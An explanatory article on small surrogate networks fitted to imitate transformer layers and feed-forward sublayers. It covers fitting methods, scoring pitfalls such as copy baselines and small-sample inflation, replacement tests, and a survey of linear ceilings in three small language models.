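# Small surrogate networks that imitate transformer layers

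## What is a transformer layer, and what is a surrogate for one?

A surrogate for a transformer layer is a small neural network trained to reproduce what one layer of a larger, trained language model does to the vectors passing through it. Researchers run the large model on some text, record the layer's inputs and outputs, and fit the small network to those recordings without changing the large model. A surrogate that fits well might be able to replace the layer and use less computation. If a very simple network fits well, that is some evidence that what the layer does is simple too.

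The transformer is the architecture behind almost all current large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. The length of that vector is the model's width, $d$, which is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and 2,048 in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. A stack of layers, which many papers call blocks, then revises the vectors one layer after another. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

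### One token's path through a layer

A transformer layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward sublayer (also known as the MLP or FFN), which transforms each token's vector separately. Each position has a running vector called the residual stream. Both sublayers read from the residual stream, compute something from it, and add the result back.

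Suppose the vector $x_i$ enters a layer at position $i$. In most current models two steps follow:

$$a_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_1), \dots, \mathrm{LN}(x_i)\big)$$

$$y_i = a_i + \mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{LN}(a_i)\big)$$

LN is layer normalisation, which standardises a vector by subtracting the mean of its coordinates and dividing by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. It is applied only to the copy of the stream that the sublayer takes as input, so the stream itself stays unnormalised.

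Inside the attention sublayer, learned matrices turn each normalised vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the values at positions up to and including $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The sum stops at $i$ so that the language model cannot use tokens it has yet to predict. A layer runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, then concatenates their outputs and uses another matrix to map the result back to width $d$.

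The layer's overall contribution is its update, $y_i - x_i$, which is the sum of the attention output and the feed-forward output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the layer this way, as the old vector plus two increments. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds that the residual stream is the only channel through which parts of the model pass information across layers and positions. This matters for surrogates because recording the stream at every position before and after a layer captures everything the layer received and everything it passed on.

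The placement of the normalisation determines whether the stream is a plain running sum. Vaswani's original 2017 design computed $\mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$, normalising the stream itself after every addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) found that this placement makes the expected gradients near the output large at initialisation, so training needs a careful warm-up of the learning rate. The warm-up becomes unnecessary when the normalisation is inside the sublayer's branch, as in the two formulas above. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes this second arrangement (pre-norm) as prevalent and the original one as superseded. It also covers a newer variant, peri-norm, which normalises both the input and the output of a sublayer. The stream is a plain running sum under pre-norm and peri-norm. Under the 2017 design,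 a layer also rescales its input, so its update mixes new content with rescaled old content.

### Inside the feed-forward sublayer

Write $u$ for the normalised vector that the feed-forward sublayer reads. The ordinary version is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(u) = \phi(uW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

where $W_1$ expands the vector from width $d$ to a larger hidden width, typically $4d$, and $W_2$ brings it back. The function $\phi$ acts on each hidden coordinate separately. In the 2017 transformer it was ReLU, $\max(0, z)$; GPT-2 uses a smoother relative, GELU, which is $z\,\Phi(z)$ with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. One can read the formula unit by unit. Each hidden unit takes one weighted sum of the input, $\phi$ sets how strongly the unit responds, and the unit then adds its own row of $W_2$, scaled by that response, to the output. Without $\phi$ the two matrices would multiply out into a single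 $d \times d$ matrix and the sublayer would be a linear map (plus a constant). Everything that a linear surrogate misses in an ordinary feed-forward sublayer comes from $\phi$.

Most recent open models use a gated version instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several, of which SwiGLU became the common one:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(u) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(uW) \otimes uV\big)\,W_2$$

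Swish is $z\,\sigma(z)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The sublayer now has three matrices, which *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) labels the gate, up and down projections. The multiplication matters for imitating the sublayer because, even without Swish, the output would contain products of pairs of input coordinates. A gated sublayer therefore has a source of nonlinearity that the ordinary one lacks. How much a trained model uses this nonlinearity on real text has to be measured.

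Shazeer's case for gating was experimental. On a text-infilling task with parameters and computation held equal, SwiGLU had a held-out log-perplexity (average prediction loss, lower is better) of 1.636, against 1.677 for the ReLU version. He offered no explanation for the improvement and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons for gating's advantage poorly understood, and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

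The sizes of these parts set the scale against which a surrogate counts as small. At width 768, leaving out biases and normalisation:

| Part of the layer | Weight matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sublayer | four of 768 × 768 | 2,359,296 ($4d^2$) |
| Ordinary feed-forward sublayer, hidden width 3,072 | two of 768 × 3,072 | 4,718,592 ($8d^2$) |
| Gated feed-forward sublayer, hidden width 2,048 | three of 768 × 2,048 | 4,718,592 ($8d^2$) |
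| Gated feed-forward sublayer, hidden width 3,072 | three of 768 × 3,072 | 7,077,888 ($12d^2$) |

With biases, the ordinary sublayer has 4,722,432 parameters, the figure Whipp (2026) gives for GPT-2 in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (This is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from models of 124 to about 160 million parameters.) Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third so that adding a third matrix would not increase the parameter count. llama-160m, a small model with the Llama architecture, has three matrices but keeps 3,072 hidden units, so its sublayer is larger. A single linear map from 768 inputs to 768 outputs, bias included, has 590,592 parameters. That is about an eighth as many as GPT-2's feed-forward sublayer and a twelfth as many as llama-160m's, so the compression ratio depends on the target as much as on the surrogate.

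The feed-forward sublayer thus holds two-thirds of a layer's weights. Vijayakumar (2022), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, gives the same fraction for the whole model, which is correct only without the embedding tables. In the smallest GPT-2, the twelve feed-forward sublayers have about 57 million of the 124 million parameters, or 46%. They are still the largest single component, which is a good reason to build surrogates for them first.

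### What a surrogate imitates

Let $f$ be the part of the model under study, with its weights frozen, and let $g$ be a smaller network with parameters of its own. Each time the model processes a token, $f$ receives some input $x$ and produces $f(x)$; the two together make one activation pair. Training looks for parameters that make

$$\| g(x) - f(x) \|^2$$

small on average over the recorded pairs, and researchers then score $g$ on pairs that they kept out of training.

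Whipp's procedure is simple. He runs a corpus through the frozen model once, with a hook on one feed-forward sublayer that saves an input row and an output row for every token. Then he fits a standalone map $g$ to these rows. No gradient passes through the transformer, and the fitting doesn't use the sublayer's weights or the next word in the text, so $g$ is fitted to $f$ only at the inputs that the corpus produces. In GPT-2, $f$ is defined for every list of 768 numbers, but ordinary text produces only a small fraction of them.

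Several parts of a model can play the role of $f$:

- The feed-forward sublayer, where one vector goes in and one comes out.
- The attention sublayer, where the input is the sequence of vectors up to the current position.
- A whole layer, which contains both sublayers. The surrogate can aim at the layer's output or only at its update. The choice matters for scoring, since the output already contains the input.
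- A run of consecutive layers, treated as one function from the stream before the first to the stream after the last.

Vaswani and colleagues apply the feed-forward network "to each position separately and identically", so this sublayer returns the same output for the same vector, even in two different texts. A surrogate for this sublayer therefore needs only that vector as input, and any error comes from too little capacity, too little data or poor fitting.

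The attention sublayer's output at a position also depends on earlier positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as reading from the residual streams of the current and earlier positions, selecting which to attend to, and writing the result into the current stream. At the input to GPT-2's first layer, the stream at each position is still the token's embedding plus a position embedding. If the fifth token of a text is "bank", its vector there is the same whether the preceding words are about rivers or loans. The attention sublayer returns different outputs in the two cases because the earlier positions hold different vectors. A surrogate that saw only $x_i$ would have to return the same output for both. Its squared error would be lowest if it returned the average output over all the contexts in which $x_i$ occurs, and making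 the surrogate larger would not remove the error due to variation around that average.

The handicap may be milder deeper in the model, where earlier layers have already written information about the context into $x_i$, and some of what attention will fetch may be predictable from it. This isn't guaranteed, though, and a surrogate for a whole layer normally has its own attention mechanism. For example, *Forward Self-Model Checkpoints*, a set of trained networks on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a surrogate for one layer of Llama 3.2 1B. This surrogate is itself a one-layer transformer, with a single attention head of width 128 and a SwiGLU sublayer of 4,096 hidden units. Only about one million of its 26.2 million parameters belong to the attention head. It was trained on frozen activations from 100 million tokens.

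### Related methods and origins

Knowledge distillation, as Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015, also trains a small network on the outputs of a large one. Those outputs are the large model's final predictions, and the small network can compute them in any way. But a surrogate has to match the model at one specified place inside it, so we can compare the two part by part and replace the original part with the surrogate.

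Pruning removes or zeroes some of the layer's own weights, as *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity* does for gated feed-forward sublayers, so what remains is part of the original layer. A surrogate is a separate network that starts from new weights, so even a perfect fit doesn't show that any of its units corresponds to a unit in the layer.

Probes are closer to surrogates in technique. Vijayakumar describes the usual recipe, which is to extract activations from the network and train an auxiliary classifier, often a logistic regression, to predict a linguistic property such as part of speech. The labels come from outside the model, typically from human annotators. A probe's success shows that the activations carry information about the property, but not what the next layer does with them. A surrogate is trained to predict the layer's own output, so it describes a computation, and any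 text yields new training pairs without annotation.

Fitting one network to the inside of another goes back at least to FitNets (2014), by Romero and colleagues. To get a better thin, deep student network, they first trained one of its middle layers to predict a middle layer of the teacher, using a small connecting map because the widths differed. They then trained the whole student on the teacher's outputs. Model stitching uses a similar idea for measurement. It joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small trainable connector, to test whether the combined network still works. Whipp places his method near both distillation and stitching, but he uses exact fits to measure structure as well as to compress.

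The other source of the idea is the "forward model" of motor control. Huettig (2025), in *Forward Models in the Brain*, describes the cerebellum as maintaining two internal models, an inverse model that generates motor commands and a forward model that makes predictions. In robotics, a forward model likewise predicts the next state from the current state and an action (*State Representation Learning for Control*, 2018). *Forward Self-Model Checkpoints* uses the term for a network that predicts a model's later-layer activations from its earlier ones. The analogy is loose because a transformer layer takes no separate action as input, and the step is through depth instead of time.

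The term "self-model" can also mislead when applied to a surrogate. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) trained networks to predict some of their own hidden activations alongside their main task, to test whether this would make the networks simpler. A surrogate's target is frozen, so training the surrogate cannot make the target easier to predict.

### Two purposes

People build surrogates to save computation or to understand the layer, and these aims can call for different designs. An ordinary feed-forward sublayer uses about $8d^2$ multiplications per token, while a linear map uses about $d^2$. A surrogate meant to save computation should be small, run fast on real hardware and leave the model's predictions intact, but people don't need to be able to interpret its weights. When the aim is understanding, the surrogate may be larger than the original. Transcoders,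 for instance, are wide surrogates in which only a few hidden units are active on each token, so that a person can study the units one at a time.

In Whipp's work, a single linear map serves both aims. He treats a close fit as evidence that a sublayer is structurally simple, and the map has one eighth as many parameters as the sublayer. When the fit is poor, the two aims require different surrogates. An engineer would add hidden units until the error was tolerable, but a researcher who wanted to know how far the sublayer is from linear would keep the linear map, because its error measures that distance and a bigger surrogate would hide it.

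## How is a surrogate trained and scored?

Researchers record pairs of input and output activations from the frozen model, fit the surrogate to most of them by minimising squared error, and score it on the rest. Most studies also include a replacement test, in which researchers substitute the surrogate for the original part in the running model and measure how much the next-token predictions change.

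Whipp records 15,000 to 30,000 pairs per feed-forward sublayer from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and holds out the last 20%. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026), also a single-author preprint, covers six models with 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Balogh fits surrogates on the first 10,000 tokens of the larger WikiText-103 and evaluates them on text from tokens 30,000 to 80,000.

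Both authors hold out contiguous stretches of text. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a random split would put near-duplicates on both sides and make the scores too high. Whipp also refitted his linear maps on five different contiguous splits, and the standard deviation of R² across splits was 0.024 on average and 0.062 at worst. Retraining his nonlinear surrogates with new random seeds typically changed R² by 0.001 or less. A seed changes only the initial weights and the order of the training examples, so that smaller figure doesn't measure how R² would change on other text.

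### Fitting a linear map exactly

When the surrogate is a linear map, the fitting problem has an exact solution. Stack the $n$ recorded inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs as the rows of $Y$. The task is to find a matrix $W$ and a bias $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \| x_i W + b - y_i \|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The term with $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares.

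Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \bar y - \bar x W$, where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the average input and output. Substituting this back removes the bias from the problem and leaves the centred matrices $X_c$ and $Y_c$, from which the averages have been subtracted. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero then gives

$$W = (X_c^\top X_c + \lambda I)^{-1} X_c^\top Y_c$$

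Balogh computes this through the singular value decomposition $X_c = U S V^\top$, which splits the inputs into perpendicular directions (the columns of $V$), each with a size $s_j$. The solution becomes

$$W = V \,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{s_j}{s_j^2 + \lambda}\right) U^\top Y_c$$

Without the penalty, the middle factor would be $1/s_j$, which is very large for a direction in which the inputs hardly vary, so a little noise there would produce large weights. The penalty multiplies the fitted prediction along each direction by $s_j^2/(s_j^2+\lambda)$. At Balogh's setting of $\lambda = 0.01$, this shrinks the prediction by 1% along a direction with $s_j = 1$ and by half along one with $s_j = 0.1$. With 10,000 tokens, $s_j = 0.1$ corresponds to a variance of one millionth, so the penalty noticeably affects only directions in which the inputs are almost constant.

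The linear ceiling is the held-out R² of the exact least-squares map. No other linear surrogate can exceed it by more than sampling error, and its value doesn't depend on a learning rate or random seed.

### Why gradient descent can fall short

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can leave a linear surrogate far short of the best linear fit. Whipp used it to train a linear map on the second feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2. After 3,000 steps the map had an R² of about 0.25, while the exact solution scores 0.95. Someone who had only the trained map would have concluded that the sublayer was mostly nonlinear.

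The cause is the shape of the input data. Let $\mu_j$ be the variance of the inputs along direction $j$ (an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix). Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error in the weights along that direction by $1 - \eta\mu_j$, up to a constant that $\eta$ can absorb. The learning rate has to stay below $2/\mu_{\max}$, or the error along the direction of largest variance would grow at every step. With $\eta = 1/\mu_{\max}$, the fraction of the error left after $t$ steps is

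$$\left(1 - \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_{\max}}\right)^t$$

After 3,000 training steps, a direction with a thousandth of the largest variance still has 5% of its initial error, while one with a hundred-thousandth of the largest variance still has 97%.

The condition number of the covariance is the ratio of its largest variance to its smallest. Whipp measures about $3 \times 10^7$ for this sublayer, and Balogh gives $10^7$ to $10^8$ as typical of transformer activations. Whipp attributes the high condition number to outlier features, a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest. He finds that the linear map needs about 50,000 steps to converge. That is far fewer than the condition number alone would suggest, presumably because the directions with the least variance contribute little to the output.

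Bad conditioning also makes the computed exact solution less accurate, because of rounding error. Forming $X_c^\top X_c$ squares the condition number of $X_c$. If the covariance has a condition number of $3 \times 10^7$, $X_c$ has one of about 5,500, so decomposing $X_c$ directly loses much less precision in 32-bit arithmetic.

Nonlinear surrogates have no closed-form solution, so researchers have to train them step by step and can't be sure that they have finished. The linear ceiling gives a partial check, because a network that can represent the best linear map but scores below it needs more training. In one experiment, Whipp freezes a linear branch at the least-squares solution and trains only an added nonlinear branch, so any gain over the ceiling comes from the added branch. He stops training when the held-out score no longer improves.

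### R² and cosine similarity

For held-out outputs $y_i$ with mean $\bar y$ and predictions $\hat y_i$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|y_i - \hat y_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|y_i - \bar y\|^2}$$

A perfect surrogate scores 1. Always predicting the mean scores 0, and a surrogate that does worse than the mean has a negative score.

The sums run over all coordinates, so coordinates with large variance dominate them. In the GPT-2 sublayer just described, one output coordinate has about 100 times the median variance. Whipp therefore also computes R² for each output coordinate and reports the median, which gives every coordinate the same weight.

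Cosine similarity compares only directions:

$$\cos(y, \hat y) = \frac{y \cdot \hat y}{\|y\|\,\|\hat y\|}$$

Researchers average cosine similarity over tokens. It ignores length, so a prediction with the right direction and twice the right length has a cosine similarity of 1, although its squared error is as large as that of predicting zero. Cosine similarity also doesn't subtract the mean output. If all the outputs share a large common component, a surrogate that always returned this component would have a high cosine similarity and an R² of zero.

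R² and mean cosine can rank surrogates in opposite orders. Whipp's linear map for the second feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 has an R² of 0.954 and a mean cosine of 0.650. The map for the eleventh has a lower R², 0.736, but a higher mean cosine, 0.845. Every token counts equally in the mean cosine, whereas a few tokens or coordinates with very large values can account for most of R².

### The copy baseline

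A surrogate for a whole layer can score well by returning its input unchanged, because the layer's update is often small compared with the input.

Suppose the input $x$ has norm 10 and the layer adds an update $u$ of norm 2, perpendicular to $x$. The output $y = x + u$ has squared norm $100 + 4 = 104$. For the prediction $\hat y = x$,

$$\cos(y, x) = \frac{100}{10\sqrt{104}} \approx 0.98$$

The squared error is 4, which is 4% of the output's squared norm. If the vectors have zero mean over the data and every token looks like this one, copying the input gives an R² of 0.96, even though it captures nothing of what the layer did.

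Taking the update as the target removes the illusion. Copying the input amounts to predicting an update of zero, which scores an R² of 0. Now take a surrogate that captures half of the update's squared norm, so that its squared error is 2. This is a large improvement, but the scores against the full output hardly register it:

| Prediction | Cosine with output | R², output as target | R², update as target |
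|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 0.981 | 0.962 | 0 |
| Input plus half of the update (by squared norm) | 0.990 | 0.981 | 0.50 |
| Exact output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In general, for a surrogate with a given error,

$$1 - R^2_{\text{output}} = \left(1 - R^2_{\text{update}}\right) \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

so anyone who knows the two variances can convert one score into the other. A score against the full output needs the copy baseline for the same layer beside it. This applies to the cosine of 0.937 that *Forward Self-Model Checkpoints* gives for its surrogate of one Llama 3.2 1B layer. The scores of Whipp and Balogh don't have this problem, because the output of a feed-forward sublayer, before the model adds it to the residual stream, is already an increment.

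A linear surrogate fitted exactly makes the same errors whether its target is the layer's output or its update (the output minus the input), so the choice of target changes only the score. The best map to the output is the best map to the update plus the identity matrix. A ridge penalty breaks this equivalence because it pulls the output map towards zero when the target is the output, and towards the identity when the target is the update. A nonlinear network trained on the full output also has to learn to pass its input through, unless it has a skip connection.

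### Too little data

A linear map from 2,048 inputs has 2,048 weights for each output coordinate, plus a bias. If the training set has only a few times that many rows, least squares will fit some chance patterns in those rows, and the map will do worse on new text than the best linear map would.

The size of this effect has a simple formula under idealised assumptions. Suppose one output coordinate is $y = x\beta + e$, where $\beta$ is the best linear map and $e$ is the part that no linear map captures, with variance $\sigma^2$ and independent of $x$. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give a short derivation. The error in the fitted weights has covariance $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$, so the extra squared error on a new input is on average

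$$\sigma^2 \,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(X^\top X)^{-1}\big]\right)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. For Gaussian inputs and $p$ input coordinates, the expected inverse is $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$. The two covariances cancel and the extra error is $\sigma^2 p/(n-p-1)$. Bad conditioning therefore doesn't increase it.

Adding the error $\sigma^2$ that was there anyway, the total test error is larger than that of the best linear map by the factor

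$$1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}$$

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, state the same factor and credit it to Breiman and Freedman (1983). The measured score is then approximately

$$R^2_{\text{measured}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - R^2_{\text{true}}\right)\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

With $n = 12{,}000$ and $p = 2{,}048$ the factor is 1.206. A true R² of 0.20 leaves 0.80 unexplained, which grows to 0.965, so the measured R² is about 0.04. A good fit suffers much less, because it has less unexplained variance to inflate:

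| Inputs $p$ | Training rows $n$ | Inflation of test error | Measured R² if the true value is 0.20 | Measured R² if the true value is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 12,000 | 7% | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 2,048 | 12,000 | 21% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 2,048 | 24,000 | 9% | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 2,560 | 10,000 | 34% | −0.08 | 0.93 |

Scores on the training rows, by contrast, are too high. *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) derives an expected training error of $\sigma^2(n-p)/n$ for a linear model with $p$ inputs fitted to $n$ rows, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With 12,000 rows and 2,048 inputs, a true R² of 0.20 would look like 0.34 on the training rows.

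This matters for one of Whipp's results. He tested two feed-forward sublayers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and a width of 2,048, and found linear ceilings of only 0.04 to 0.07. He took this as confirmation that such a sublayer is very hard to imitate with a single simple layer, though he called the result "directional only". He usually uses 15,000 to 30,000 rows, with 12,000 to 24,000 of them for fitting. Inverting the formula gives true values of about 0.20 to 0.23 with 12,000 training rows, or 0.12 to 0.15 with 24,000.

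Whipp's scores for individual coordinates also suggest a shortage of data. The median R² was −0.02 in the earlier sublayer and −0.21 in the deeper one. With unlimited data, the best linear map can't do worse than predicting the mean, so scores below zero come from estimation error or from a difference between the training and test text. With 12,000 training rows, the formula predicts −0.21 for a coordinate that has no linear relation to the input. After this correction, TinyLlama's sublayers would still be far from linear, but much less extreme than the raw scores suggest.

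Balogh uses 10,000 fitting tokens for every model, which creates a similar problem when comparing them. The inflation is about 8% at width 768 and 34% at width 2,560, so his wider models are at a disadvantage, though his ridge penalty may offset some of it.

The formula is only a rough guide for real activations. In a surrogate study, $e$ depends on $x$ because it is the nonlinear part of a deterministic function. Neighbouring rows are also not independent, and activations have outliers. When Sudjianto and Burakov simulated heavy-tailed inputs with $p = 5$ and 27 rows, which is close to TinyLlama's ratio of rows to inputs, the extra error was 20% larger than the formula gives. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that Gaussian inputs are close to the most favourable case in high dimension, so the correction is more likely to be too small than too large.

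One of Whipp's comparisons supports this. When he doubled the number of rows, his linear ceiling for the eleventh feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 rose from 0.67 to 0.74, whereas the formula predicts a rise to only 0.68. He attributes the difference to which tokens were in the sample. The safest remedy is to record more text, which requires few resources, and check that the score has stopped rising.

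### The replacement test

R² treats all errors of the same size alike, but some may affect the later layers more than others. The replacement test measures this effect directly. The surrogate's output replaces the original output in the running model, and all the later layers compute from it.

The most common measure is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

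Whipp reports the change in perplexity as a difference and Balogh as a percentage. A difference depends heavily on the model's original perplexity. In Whipp's tests, replacing GPT-2's second feed-forward sublayer with a linear map raises perplexity by 0.77 from a base of 64.25, or 1.2%. The same replacement in llama-160m raises it by 16.21 from 41.17, or 39%. Percentages are easier to compare, because a rise by a fraction $r$ always means an increase of $\log(1+r)$ in the average loss.

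Some researchers train the surrogate further after inserting it, which Whipp calls healing. A healed surrogate has to be compared with an original that has had the same training. Whipp trained each inserted surrogate for 200 steps on Wikipedia text while keeping the rest of the model fixed. With the healed linear map, GPT-2's perplexity was 6.92 lower than the unmodified model's. But GPT-2's training data had excluded Wikipedia, so the extra training gave the altered model an unfair advantage. When Whipp gave the original sublayer the same 200 steps, perplexity fell by 20.70.

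Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. A surrogate could make some tokens more likely and others less likely and leave the average almost unchanged. KL divergence compares the whole distributions. If $P$ is the original model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ is the altered model's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

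where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, so changes at different positions can't cancel. *Copy Suppression* (2023) shows how much cancellation can hide. Its authors replaced one attention head in GPT-2 with a simplified version. By the net change in loss, the simplified head recovered 82% of the original's effect. By the absolute change in loss at each token, it recovered 45%.

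Percentages like these need a zero point, and so does KL recovery, which is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{surrogate}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{ablated}})}$$

Here $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the model's distribution after the experimenter ablates the original part, or removes it without a proper substitute. A recovery of 0% means the surrogate is no better than the ablation, and 100% means the predictions are unchanged.

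There are several ways to ablate a layer, and the choice affects a surrogate's recovery score. Setting the layer's whole output to zero erases the residual stream, including everything earlier layers wrote to it. Replacing the output with its average over many tokens keeps what the tokens have in common. Copying the input to the output removes only the layer's own update. Suppose a surrogate causes a KL divergence of 0.13. Its recovery is 74% if copying the input causes a divergence of 0.5, and 97% if zeroing the output causes a divergence of 5.

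This problem also arises with sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct an activation vector from a small number of active units. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even very poor reconstructions get high scores. Its largest autoencoder scores 98.2% against this baseline, but the paper favors measuring how much computation it would take to train a language model with the same loss. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the average activation as its baseline instead. This test is stricter because the average already contains the most common features. It also avoids feeding later layers a vector of zeros, which they would never receive in normal use.

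For a whole-layer surrogate, copying the input is the most informative zero point, because recovery then measures how much of the layer's own contribution the surrogate reproduces. *Forward Self-Model Checkpoints* lists a KL recovery of 74% for its Llama surrogate and 94% for a surrogate of one layer in a 28.9-million-parameter GPT-2, but doesn't specify which ablation sets the zero point for either figure. The 74% could therefore mean that the surrogate reproduces most of what the layer adds, or only that it does much less harm than erasing the residual stream.

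## How much of a feed-forward sublayer can one linear map reproduce?

In three small models, Whipp found that one linear map could reproduce from a fifth to more than 99% of the variance in a feed-forward sublayer's output. Neither a sublayer's depth nor its activation function predicted where in that range it would fall. A better-known result that seems to show transformers are almost linear throughout comes from scoring whole layers, with the residual stream included, rather than feed-forward sublayers alone.

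### The claim that transformers are nearly linear

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the vectors entering a layer with the vectors leaving it, in open models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. Their linearity score is

$$1 - \min_A \| \tilde X A - \tilde Y \|^2$$

Here $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the centred inputs and outputs, each scaled so that its squared entries sum to one. The score is therefore the R² of the best linear map from the inputs to the layer's full output. The formula uses the same vectors for fitting and scoring. All the models scored close to 1, and the headline figure is 0.99.

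Much of this comes from copying the layer's input. The same paper reports that each layer adds a vector with a very low norm compared with the residual stream. If this update accounts for only 1% of the output's variance, copying the input unchanged already scores 0.99.

When they subtracted each layer's input and scored the update alone, linearity dropped significantly. They plot this drop but give no number for it in the text, though their fine-tuning results set an upper limit on the score. Fine-tuning Meta's OPT-1.3B on a set of yes/no questions raised its update score by 0.382. Since no score can exceed 1, the model must have started at 0.62 or lower. The same reasoning gives at most 0.64 for OPT-2.7B and 0.81 for Llama 2 7B, and the true values may be much lower.

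In another experiment, they trained models of 150 and 650 million parameters with a penalty that pushed the vectors of successive layers towards the same direction. This made the layers' updates less linear, so similarity between successive layers is a poor guide to how linear the computation is.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a single-author company preprint, reports how well linear maps predict the update itself. Their R² is about 0.95 throughout GPT-2. In Mistral 7B, it rises from 0.17 in the first layer to 0.45 in the sixth and 0.93 in the last. The Mistral figures are shaky because Salfati fitted maps with 4,096 inputs to 8,192 tokens and appears to have scored them on those same tokens. With only twice as many tokens as inputs, ordinary least squares would explain about half the variance of pure noise. Two of the Mistral scores are lower than that, presumably because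 of his ridge penalty. His R² doesn't subtract the average update, so a large component common to all tokens would raise the GPT-2 figure.

All these scores combine attention with the feed-forward sublayer, but attention seems easier to replace. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) fitted separate linear regressions to the parts of GPT-2's layers and found that replacing attention did less harm than replacing the feed-forward or normalisation steps. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, found a similar contrast in Mistral 7B. Replacing eight attention sublayers with linear maps lowered average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 70.2 to 70.0, while replacing eight whole layers lowered it to 59.4. A rival method that deletes eight layers scored 56.2, so the whole-layer maps recovered little of the accuracy lost by deletion.

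### Whipp's survey of 36 sublayers

Whipp measured the linear ceiling of every feed-forward sublayer in GPT-2, llama-160m and Pythia-160m, a model from the research group EleutherAI. All three have twelve layers and a width of 768. GPT-2 and Pythia use ordinary sublayers with GELU, while llama-160m uses the gated SwiGLU. (Whipp counts from zero, so the third sublayer in this table is his block 2.)

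| Sublayer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

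The three models share no trend in linearity over depth. GPT-2 is most linear near the start and least linear in its ninth sublayer. Pythia becomes steadily more linear over its second half. In llama-160m, the fourth sublayer is almost perfectly linear by this measure, but the fifth has a ceiling of only 0.39.

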